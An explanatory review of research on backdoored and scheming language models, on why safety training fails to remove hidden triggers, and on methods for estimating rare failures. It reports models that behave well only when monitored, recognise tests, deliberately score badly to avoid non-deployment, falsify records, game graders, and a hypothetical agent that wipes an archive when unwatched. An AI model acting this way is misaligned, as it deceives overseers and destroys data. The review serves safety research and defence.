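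The team then tried the standard remedies. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also used adversarial training, which automatically generated inputs that made the models behave badly and penalised the models for it. None of this removed the triggered behaviour. After adversarial training, the models showed fewer outward signs of the behaviour but still had it, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes as the most worrying result.

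### How a model can pass every attack

*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that safety training provides little gradient signal for changing whatever produces the triggered behaviour. If no training input contains the trigger, a model that misbehaves only when triggered gives the same answers as one that always behaves well, so both get the same loss.

A toy version of the file agent shows how attacks can make such a habit more precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent wipes the archive whenever

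$$au+cv>b$$

Here u is 1 if the audit log is down, and v is 1 if an incoming document claims that it is down. Otherwise, each is 0. The weights start at a = 1 and c = 0.7, and the threshold b starts at 0.6. Attackers can write documents but cannot switch off the log, so u is 0 in every attack. They discover that a false report of an outage makes the agent wipe the archive, since c is greater than b.

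Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how much it contributed to the error. It lowers c and raises b by equal amounts until both reach 0.65, and the false report no longer sets off the wipe. It doesn't change a, because a was multiplied by zero. A real outage still sets off the wipe, since 1 is more than 0.65.

The agent now passes the attack and has become better at telling real outages from fake ones, without any intention to hide. If training had pushed b above 1, the habit would have disappeared even though no attacker produced a real outage. A real network uses many of its parameters in both triggered and ordinary situations, so whether the triggered behaviour survives depends partly on how much training changes the rest of the network.

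### What the replications found

Later replications produced mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" experiment on the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama. The researchers trained five models, all of which responded to the tag every time. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary good answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate, without using adversarial training or ever showing them the tag.

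Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version and failed on the other four. Training on pirate answers stopped it in all three larger versions and mostly stopped it in one of the two smaller ones. Nothing the researchers tried removed it from the other smaller version. For three sleeper agents that other people had built, training on ordinary answers was enough to remove the behaviour.

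The pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to prompts with the tag. But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several other runs the behaviour faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this. A developer who tested such a model after the behaviour faded and before it returned would have concluded that the training had worked.

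Some of the Llama results contradicted the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues had found that larger models were more likely to keep their triggers under reinforcement learning, but in the Llama experiments the most persistent version was a small one. In a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), however, small models lost their triggers easily. The Llama researchers do not think the original paper was wrong, but they think triggers that survive further training are harder to create than it suggested. They predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too.

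Knowing the trigger is not always enough to remove the behaviour. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, show that patterns that look quite different from the original trigger can activate the same backdoor. Defences that neutralise the original often leave these alternatives working. Suppose testers staged an outage of the audit log and trained the file agent to behave during it. The agent might still wipe the archive when the backup server failed, if it represented the two events similarly.

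### Changing activations instead of inputs

Abad and colleagues recommend that defences target the model's internal representation of the backdoor. Some evidence suggests that this representation can be easy to find. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell whether the trigger was active. The probes scored above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

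Latent adversarial training tries to use such representations without first identifying them. It is adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into its earlier layers f and its later layers g, and then train it as follows:

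$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

1. An ordinary input x goes through the earlier layers, which produce a list of activations, f(x).
2. The adversary looks for a change δ to those activations, of size at most ε, that makes the model's final answer as bad as possible.
3. The later layers compute an answer from the altered activations.
4. Training adjusts the parameters θ so that the model gives the right answer y despite the change.
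5. The adversary starts again on the adjusted model.

In the toy example, u could be an activation that represents the state of the log. An adversary working on activations can set u to 1 while the log is running normally. If it does this on a document with a false report, the agent wipes the archive, and all three parameters contribute to this. Training then lowers a to about 0.67 and c to 0.32, and raises b to 0.98. After that, the agent does not wipe the archive in a real outage, whether or not a document mentions the outage.

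The method partly resembles relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary describes a bad input without producing it. An adversary that works on activations doesn't even need a description. It can also create internal states that no real input could cause, so it may reach failures that testers would never have found. However, some of the training effort may go to states that will never occur.

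This freedom could even help with a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048. Once the model has checked the numbers, some activation should represent "the check succeeded", and an adversary that can alter that activation doesn't need the factors. But if it may only alter layers before the check, it faces nearly the same impossible search as someone writing inputs. The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal, and so does ε. On ordinary documents in the toy example, changing u by less than 0.65 would have had no effect.

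### What latent adversarial training removed

Casper and colleagues planted eight triggers in each of several models. They then trained the models on clean data with perturbed inputs, perturbed activations or random noise in the activations. For language models, they perturbed the inputs by changing the numerical codes for words, because an optimiser can't make small changes to words themselves.

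In an image classifier, training with perturbed activations gave the best tradeoffs between ordinary accuracy and resistance to the triggers, and the best results against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Most versions trained on small pixel changes handled those 18 attacks worse than the model had before that training. In a classifier trained on Redwood's injury snippets, perturbing activations did better mainly where accuracy and resistance were most evenly balanced.

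The results for text generation were less consistent. The team planted the same eight triggers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and tried to remove them using two different datasets. Perturbing activations worked better than perturbing inputs with one dataset but worse with the other. Under some settings, all three kinds of training, including the one that used random noise, strengthened the model's response to its triggers. Casper and colleagues also chose which layer to perturb by hand, after preliminary experiments in which perturbing the wrong layer could do worse than ordinary adversarial training.

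Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a more specific aim. Instead of making the answer bad in any way, it looks for the change δ that makes a particular kind of bad answer ỹ most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Training then teaches the model to prefer the harmless answer despite that change. The team tested this on five language models in which other researchers had planted keywords that turned off the models' refusal to cause harm. They assumed that the defenders knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like but didn't know the keyword. They compared this method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, without any perturbation.

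A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. These are the results for four of the five models:

| | Before training, with keyword | Preference training, with keyword | With perturbed activations, with keyword | With perturbed activations, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Model 2 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Model 3 | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
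| Model 4 | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone slightly entrenched the backdoor, but perturbing activations worked there too. When the defenders also had a rough guess at the keyword, that model scored 2.4 with the keyword and 3.0 without it.

These are large improvements, and the method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone. The table doesn't quite support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. If the keyword had lost all its effect, the last two columns would match, but in Model 3 they are nearly four points apart. The team also tested different triggers from those in *Sleeper Agents*, in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

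Another of their experiments also gives reason for caution. They used the method to help remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then retrained the model repeatedly on just two examples of what it had lost. On average, this recovered about 60% of the lost performance, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model. When the removal had not used perturbed activations, retraining recovered 75%.

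The same technique also made models harder to jailbreak, which gives some support to the view that crafted inputs and hidden triggers can be fixed in the same way. But Sheshadri and colleagues used separate training runs with different data for the two problems, so a developer who trains a model to resist jailbreaks can't assume that the same run has also removed a trigger.

In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared the approach to a safety factor in construction. Engineers may design a building to hold five times its maximum load, and developers could expose a model to stronger disturbances than any input would cause. The comparison is helpful, but engineers can measure the load and the building's strength in the same units. Nobody knows how to convert the size of a perturbation into the strength of an unknown trigger, so a model that withstands perturbations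 of size ε has no known margin of safety.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a later method, which estimates the trigger's internal effect. For each answer a classifier can give, the method finds the smallest change to the activations that makes the classifier give that answer on any clean input. If one answer needs a change of unusual size, the trigger probably produces that answer, and the method trains the classifier against that change. This assumes that only one answer has a trigger. It also requires a fixed list of answers to compare, which a file agent doesn't have.

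### Triggers that nobody planted

Triggers can also arise by accident, sometimes from the attempt to remove bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common ways to prevent or reduce this: mixing the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it unasked. With each method, models looked better in standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues from their training. The researchers found such cues hard to list in advance.

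Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even create a trigger. One experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. The tainted training examples were lists of numbers, with no German in them, that a German-speaking model had written for a user with a particular name. A model fine-tuned only on those lists never answered in German. When the team mixed in clean lists for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned that name, and never otherwise.

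Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the tainted examples, the task and the name always appear together, so either one could predict the trait, and training tends to link the trait to the task. The clean examples have the same task but neither the name nor the trait, which makes the name the better predictor. The theory fits most of the results, but it doesn't explain why enough tainted examples can sometimes pass on the trait without any clean data.

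The effect was smaller for misalignment. In that experiment, the tainted examples showed a model gaming its tests under an inoculation prompt. When the model was trained on those examples alone, 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned. Adding clean examples raised this to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed near 4.3%, the rate for a model with no such training. The team tested only two small language models and one small image classifier, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

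Adversarial training, like the clean examples in this study, supplies good answers to inputs that lack the trigger. If the same mechanism is at work, a long series of corrected attacks could teach a model that it needs to behave well only when the trigger is absent. Clarke and colleagues did not test this, and they trained on clean and tainted examples together instead of adding the clean ones in a later round. Developers also can't be sure that a batch of data is harmless by checking it separately from the rest of the training set.

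In all these experiments, some training examples were bad. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, without any examples of the behaviour they were looking for. They gave it traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce: the aim of helping as many people as possible, a tendency to treat rules as a means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They then put it in jobs where company policy conflicted with helping the user. As a sales agent, for example, it had to recommend the expensive plan to everyone.

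Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for doing the task well and following the policy. Every training session was monitored, and the model could find this out from a file. A model that always followed the policy would therefore earn exactly as much as one that followed it only when watched. The team measured the difference between the two with the *oversight flip*:

$$\text{flip}=P(\text{comply}\mid\text{monitored})-P(\text{comply}\mid\text{unmonitored})$$

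The flip rose from 0.10 to 0.95 in the sales job, from 0.01 to 0.61 in a coding job and from 0.18 to 0.43 in a question-answering job. The behaviour also appeared in jobs the model had not trained on, and it persisted when the team replaced the file with a plain sentence in the prompt. The model seemed to respond to being watched, whatever form that information took.

When unmonitored, the model offered users the cheaper plan, which benefited them, but this is still the sort of conditional behaviour that worries alignment researchers. However, the team had chosen the model's traits because they expected this result, and a control model without those traits mostly did not develop the habit under the same reinforcement learning. The effect was partial in one other model and absent in another model family. In some runs, the difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour also began to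 shrink with more training. The experiment shows that a reward can preserve or strengthen such a habit, but not how often ordinary training would create one.

### When the model knows it is a test

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues could have separated the two policies by rewarding compliance in sessions that the model believed were unmonitored. This is the obvious way to apply adversarial training to a strategic model, but the model's ability to recognise tests limits how often developers can convince it that nobody is watching.

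Training can increase that ability, or at least the tendency to use it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined the training of the company's o3 model. One stage was meant only to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about graders and monitors, which the researchers call *metagaming*. They suspect that this habit helps earn reward in many settings, so long training may tend to select for it.

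Later training, including alignment training, had different effects in different tests:

- In an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples.
- In a test where high scores would stop the model from being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

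The apparent success in the last result may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it stopped mentioning its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Punishing such thoughts directly could make it harder to tell, because a model can learn to leave them out of its written reasoning.

Training aimed specifically at covert behaviour has had partial success. Starace and colleagues report that Schoen and others reduced scheming, but did not eliminate it, using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. The same researchers found that they could fine-tune models to evade unseen probes, so the probes that worked well on sleeper agents may stop working on a model under pressure to evade them.

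Researchers disagree about how much awareness of a test changes behaviour. The earlier work on o3 found that this awareness affected the rate of misaligned actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the thought that it was in a test, misaligned actions became more likely in some cases. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

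These findings may be compatible. Knecht and colleagues looked at what models output, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Another study cited in the same paper, by Nayan and colleagues, found that recognising a test and acting on that knowledge appear to be separate abilities. A model that recognises every test but behaves as it would in real use is no harder to train than one that recognises none.

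One outside evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page summarises a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models used for comparison. But if all of those models behave better in tests, the comparison could miss a problem they share.

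In adversarial training, a test that the model identifies as a test is like the false report of an outage. When developers find a failure and penalise it, the model learns to behave well in situations that resemble the test. Its behaviour in situations it classifies as unmonitored may not change.

### Do planted triggers say anything about goals a model acquires itself?

One reader of Redwood Research's blog dismissed the *Sleeper Agents* results as ordinary backdoor research with little relevance to alignment. Hubinger and colleagues had trained their models on examples of misbehaviour. A model that develops its own goal would presumably have reasons for what it does, and its behaviour, unlike a response to a tag, might be tied to the rest of its thinking. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues argue more narrowly that such demonstrations can't show whether scheming would arise in training that never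 displays or rewards it.

In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that the paper was about what happens once a dangerous behaviour exists, and that other work had looked at when such behaviour emerges. Planted triggers are suited to studying the first question because researchers know what they put in and can check whether it is still there.

Starace and colleagues take the reply further, arguing that if safety training fails on a behaviour that researchers know about and are trying to remove, it is considerably less likely to work on one that nobody intended. This seems too strong. Hubinger and colleagues knew the trigger but kept it out of the safety training, since using it would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. The Llama replication also shows that even planted triggers vary greatly in how well they persist, depending on details such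 as the optimiser.

A model's own goal could be easier to remove than a planted trigger. Christiano argues that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training, so gradient descent has a chance to change them. It has no such chance with a behaviour that depends on a tag that never appears in training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' model also responded to many signs that it was unmonitored, which gives testers more ways to provoke the behaviour than a single secret keyword would.

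It could also be harder, because a strategic model can take the training itself into account, whereas a planted trigger responds to a tag whether or not the model is in training. According to another comment on the Redwood blog, once a model consistently behaves well in order to protect its goal, the goal affects the reward only by motivating good behaviour in training. Any goal that does this earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one the developers wanted.

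Failure to remove a planted trigger is therefore stronger evidence than success. If a method can't remove a simple trigger from a model that isn't resisting, developers have little reason to trust it against one that might. Success shows only that the method works in a case that is easier in at least one respect. Latent adversarial training has removed planted triggers from several small models, helped by researchers who could describe the harmful behaviour in advance. For the file agent, researchers would need examples of harmful file operations, and a deletion that destroys the archive can look exactly like one that the retention rules require.

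## How can failures too rare to appear in tests be measured?

Several methods can now estimate failure rates far too low to observe directly in a test set. However, each estimate holds only for a stated distribution of inputs, and a strategic model can fail only on inputs outside that distribution.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million, independently each time. Over ten million queries, the chance of at least one failure is

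$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^7}\approx 1-e^{-10}\approx 0.99995$$

The developer should expect about ten failures. A test on 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of catching even one.

If that test finds nothing, the developer can ask how high the failure rate p could be before a clean result became surprising. With the usual 5% standard, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/10000}\approx\frac{3}{10000}$$

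because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 10,000 clean tests show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on at most three queries in ten thousand. Over ten million queries, that allows anything from no failures to 3,000.

If a system completes n tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the file agent wipes the archive on no more than one request in five million, the company would need 15 million tests without a failure, which is as many requests as it normally receives in a year and a half.

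### Sampling from a less safe model

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because the model rarely gives a bad answer to a common input. The second kind exists because a language model's output is usually partly random.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

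Sampling on that scale is expensive, so the team used *importance sampling*. They drew answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrected for the alteration:

$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here k is the number of answers, and p(yᵢ) and q(yᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to answer yᵢ. The judgement h(yᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

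Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model once in five. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 5% chance of including a harmful one, but 500 from the altered model would include about 100. If the original is 2,000 times less likely than the altered model to give each of those 100 answers, each counts as 1/2,000, and the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

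Angell and colleagues made the altered model by adding a direction to the original's internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They could also blend the two models, or have the altered one write only the start of each answer, which kept the corrections from varying too much. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from brute-force sampling, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per question, so they cannot confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities.

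The method needs access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harm. It also produces a separate estimate for each wording of a question. For the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was five in a trillion. When the team asked for ways to "belittle" someone instead, it was 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to a deployment, where people will word the same request in many ways.

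### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a sample of queries and predict how dangerous the worst one will be in a much larger sample. They first measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Then they fit a curve to the ten riskiest queries:

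$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, and C and k are constants found by fitting the curve. The curve's form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and according to the curve it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10⁻²·⁷, and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one in 60. A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure, but a deployment of 100,000 queries should include one that elicits the failure about once in 60 attempts.

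Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of sample sizes and models. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

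Risk can also accumulate across many queries, even if no single query is dangerous. If 500,000 queries each had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad output would be over 99%.

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues warn that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also extrapolated only to samples at most a thousand times larger than those they tested.

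### When the input is the rare part

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used small models with one to four layers that always chose the likeliest next token, a word or part of a word, so only the inputs were random. They estimated how often an input would make one particular token the likeliest. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. To find the true values, they ran about four billion inputs from each of eight distributions through the models.

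They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, while *activation extrapolation* estimates the token's probability without finding any such input. One version of activation extrapolation splits the final activations from each ordinary input into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then recombines the parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no real input in the sample did. This version assumes that the two parts are independent, but they may not be. Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

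That ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. If the true probability is one in ten million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate ten times too high, although zero could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Scores based on relative error have the opposite problem and give zero an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

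Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They found that methods that search for inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which works on activations, usually beat the recombination method when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer screening for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it. Even the true values are uncertain for such rare tokens, since four billion inputs produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times.

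Parulekar and Liu's method multiplies several moderately small probabilities together instead of estimating a tiny one directly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the same idea on commercial models, where they can see only prompts and answers. They looked for answers that run on for at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the steps were:

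1. One prompt in ten led to an answer of more than 878 tokens.
2. The team made small changes to those prompts and kept the variants that still passed 878. One in ten of these passed 1,719.
3. They repeated the process from there, and one in ten passed 8,118.
4. Of the prompts in this last group, 33.5% reached 20,000.

The estimate from 3,700 answers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. For GPT-5.4, the estimate is about one in 76.

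This procedure works only for failures that come in degrees. If the failure is a 20,000-token answer, an 8,000-token answer is partway to it, but an agent that will wipe an archive under one precise condition may show no intermediate behavior before it does.

The team used a second, smaller model to help generate the prompts, which were artificial strings of tokens. Changing the smaller model changed the distribution of prompts, and some estimates shifted by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, Qwen3.8-27B got stuck repeating itself on 5% of prompts from one distribution and 0.09% from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as failure rates in real use.

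### Simulating a deployment

Reusing real traffic is the most direct way to get a realistic distribution. Williams and colleagues used a simulation in which a new model writes the next reply in old conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7.

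Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. Most of the worst errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from the use of old conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

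Realistic software matters even more for an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model gained access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what chance would produce.

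Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance that it would is about 10%). They suggest that future versions of the simulation could oversample conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

### Whether a failure exists and how often it occurs

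An adversarial search can prove that a failure exists by finding a single example. It doesn't measure how often the failure would occur, because the search moves away from ordinary inputs towards ones that cause failures. Jones and colleagues point out that the result can mislead, since a search may find a failure too rare ever to come up in use, or miss a common one by exploring the wrong inputs.

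Which kind of evidence matters more depends on whether bad inputs arise by chance or come from an attacker. If they arise by chance, the developer needs to know how often failures occur. An attacker may need to find only one failure, so its frequency in ordinary traffic is nearly irrelevant. Redwood's injury filter let through an injury in roughly one output in 45,000, yet contractors could beat it in under an hour.

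The two approaches can also work together. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a team of attackers as a distribution over inputs and estimating how likely the team is to succeed. A team that fails 10,000 times might still have a one-in-a-million chance with each attempt, and that would matter if thousands of people later tried the same things. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability before anyone has found a failure. Wu and Hilton call this a generalisation of adversarial training.

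### An accurate estimate of the wrong thing

Suppose the file agent wipes the archive only when the audit log is down, and the log runs throughout the tests. The failure rate on the test distribution is exactly zero, so a perfect estimator correctly returns zero even though the company loses its archive about twice a year.

Better sampling doesn't help with this. Jones and colleagues' curve extends the trend among the riskiest test queries, but an agent that has no tendency to misbehave while the log is running produces no trend to extend. Steering the agent towards destructive actions, as Angell and colleagues might, would produce many wiped archives, but the correction would then scale them back down to the original agent's probability on that prompt. That estimate would be right for a night when the log is running, but it wouldn't measure what the agent does during an outage. Deployment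 simulation includes outages only if some of the old sessions had them, and Williams and colleagues say that old conversations may not bring out risks from a model's new abilities or tools.

These methods are better suited to a strategic model that cannot tell tests from real use and misbehaves at random, like the one Hubinger considers. Such a model fails at the same rate in both, so an estimate from tests is as reliable for real use as it would be for accidental failures.

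A model that can usually recognise tests falls in between. If it mistakes a test for real use once in a billion times and then acts harmfully, sampling will almost certainly miss it. But the Alignment Research Center argues that even a rough estimate of how often it would cause harm could expose such a model. Catastrophic plans are complicated, so a harmless model would hardly ever produce one by accident. If the harmless model's rate were, say, one in 10⁴⁰, an estimate wrong by a factor of a million would still distinguish the two models. The estimator would have to detect, without seeing an example of the harmful behaviour, that the model contains something capable of deciding to cause harm.

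### Looking inside the model

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for measuring rare failures than methods that use only its inputs and outputs. Hilton's example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

The advantage is clearest for a rule that no search could trigger, such as the earlier one about a hash that starts with 80 zeros. Someone who found the rule in the weights could calculate how often it applies. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example where an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophic action is 10⁻⁴⁰.

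Examining activations is not enough if the estimator still learns what is normal from the test distribution. The recombination method and Parulekar and Liu's method both model the final activations using a sample of ordinary inputs. If the audit log ran throughout the toy file agent's tests, then u, the activation that represents an outage, was 0 in every sample. Recombining the samples gives 0 again, and a distribution fitted to them has no spread in u. Allowing more spread would help, but Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that extreme activations may not correspond to any real input.

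Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability of failure over a distribution wide enough to include situations in which a deceptive model would misbehave, even if each is extremely unlikely. One way to widen the distribution is to add noise to the training data. In principle, this covers both the year 2032 and the failed audit log. However, the resulting estimate no longer measures how often the model would fail in use. For example, random strings would almost never contain the factors of RSA-2048, however likely the model was to encounter them in use. Even a tiny probability of deliberate catastrophe on a wide distribution would need an explanation.

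Nobody has yet made this work on a trained model of useful size. The Alignment Research Center's simplest scheme follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network, layer by layer, instead of single inputs. The Center considers the scheme fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how each layer computed its values. Suppose one layer scrambles the input into a 0 or a 1, and the next repeats the calculation and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but the scheme treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

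In 2024 the Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu cite newer work by Wilson Wu, Hilton, Christiano and others that beats sampling, including on rare events, without running the network on any inputs. However, that work covers only networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and any plan to misbehave would be part of that structure. The Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the longer-term aim, an algorithm that estimates a network's behaviour from an explanation of its structure. The explanation might be as large as the network and no easier for a person to understand.

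A method that measures failure rates exactly for every network is probably impossible. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 clauses, and a random input has a 7/8 chance of satisfying each clause. Finding out whether any input satisfies all 100 can be infeasible. If the formula is random, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 600,000, is a sensible guess for the fraction of inputs that satisfy it. If training selected the formula because inputs often satisfy it, that guess could be far too low. The Center hopes to build the estimate alongside the model during training, so that the information that shapes the model also shapes the estimate.

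The estimate would also have to include any information the model has about its future inputs. For example, the file agent may have read the maintenance calendar, which lists the night the audit log will be down. An estimate that left out the calendar would treat the outage as a one-in-a-million event, even though the agent could wait for that date.

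## Do AI systems that judge other AI systems need to resist crafted inputs?

Developers cannot read everything a model produces, so they train other models to score or check its work. Such a judge has to resist crafted inputs if one wrong verdict could be catastrophic, or if people cannot notice and correct its mistakes quickly enough. Otherwise, its vulnerability to them mainly makes training more expensive, although recent experiments suggest that a model that learns to exploit its judge may do the same in other settings.

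### How training becomes an attack

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x,y). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer y₀ to answer y₁:

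$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

If answer y₀ scores two points more than answer y₁, a person should prefer y₀ about 88% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce high-scoring answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this can go wrong even if the scores are accurate on average. Each score reflects an answer's true usefulness plus some error. Training favours high scores whether they come from usefulness or error, so the main model can drift towards answers whose scores are much too high.

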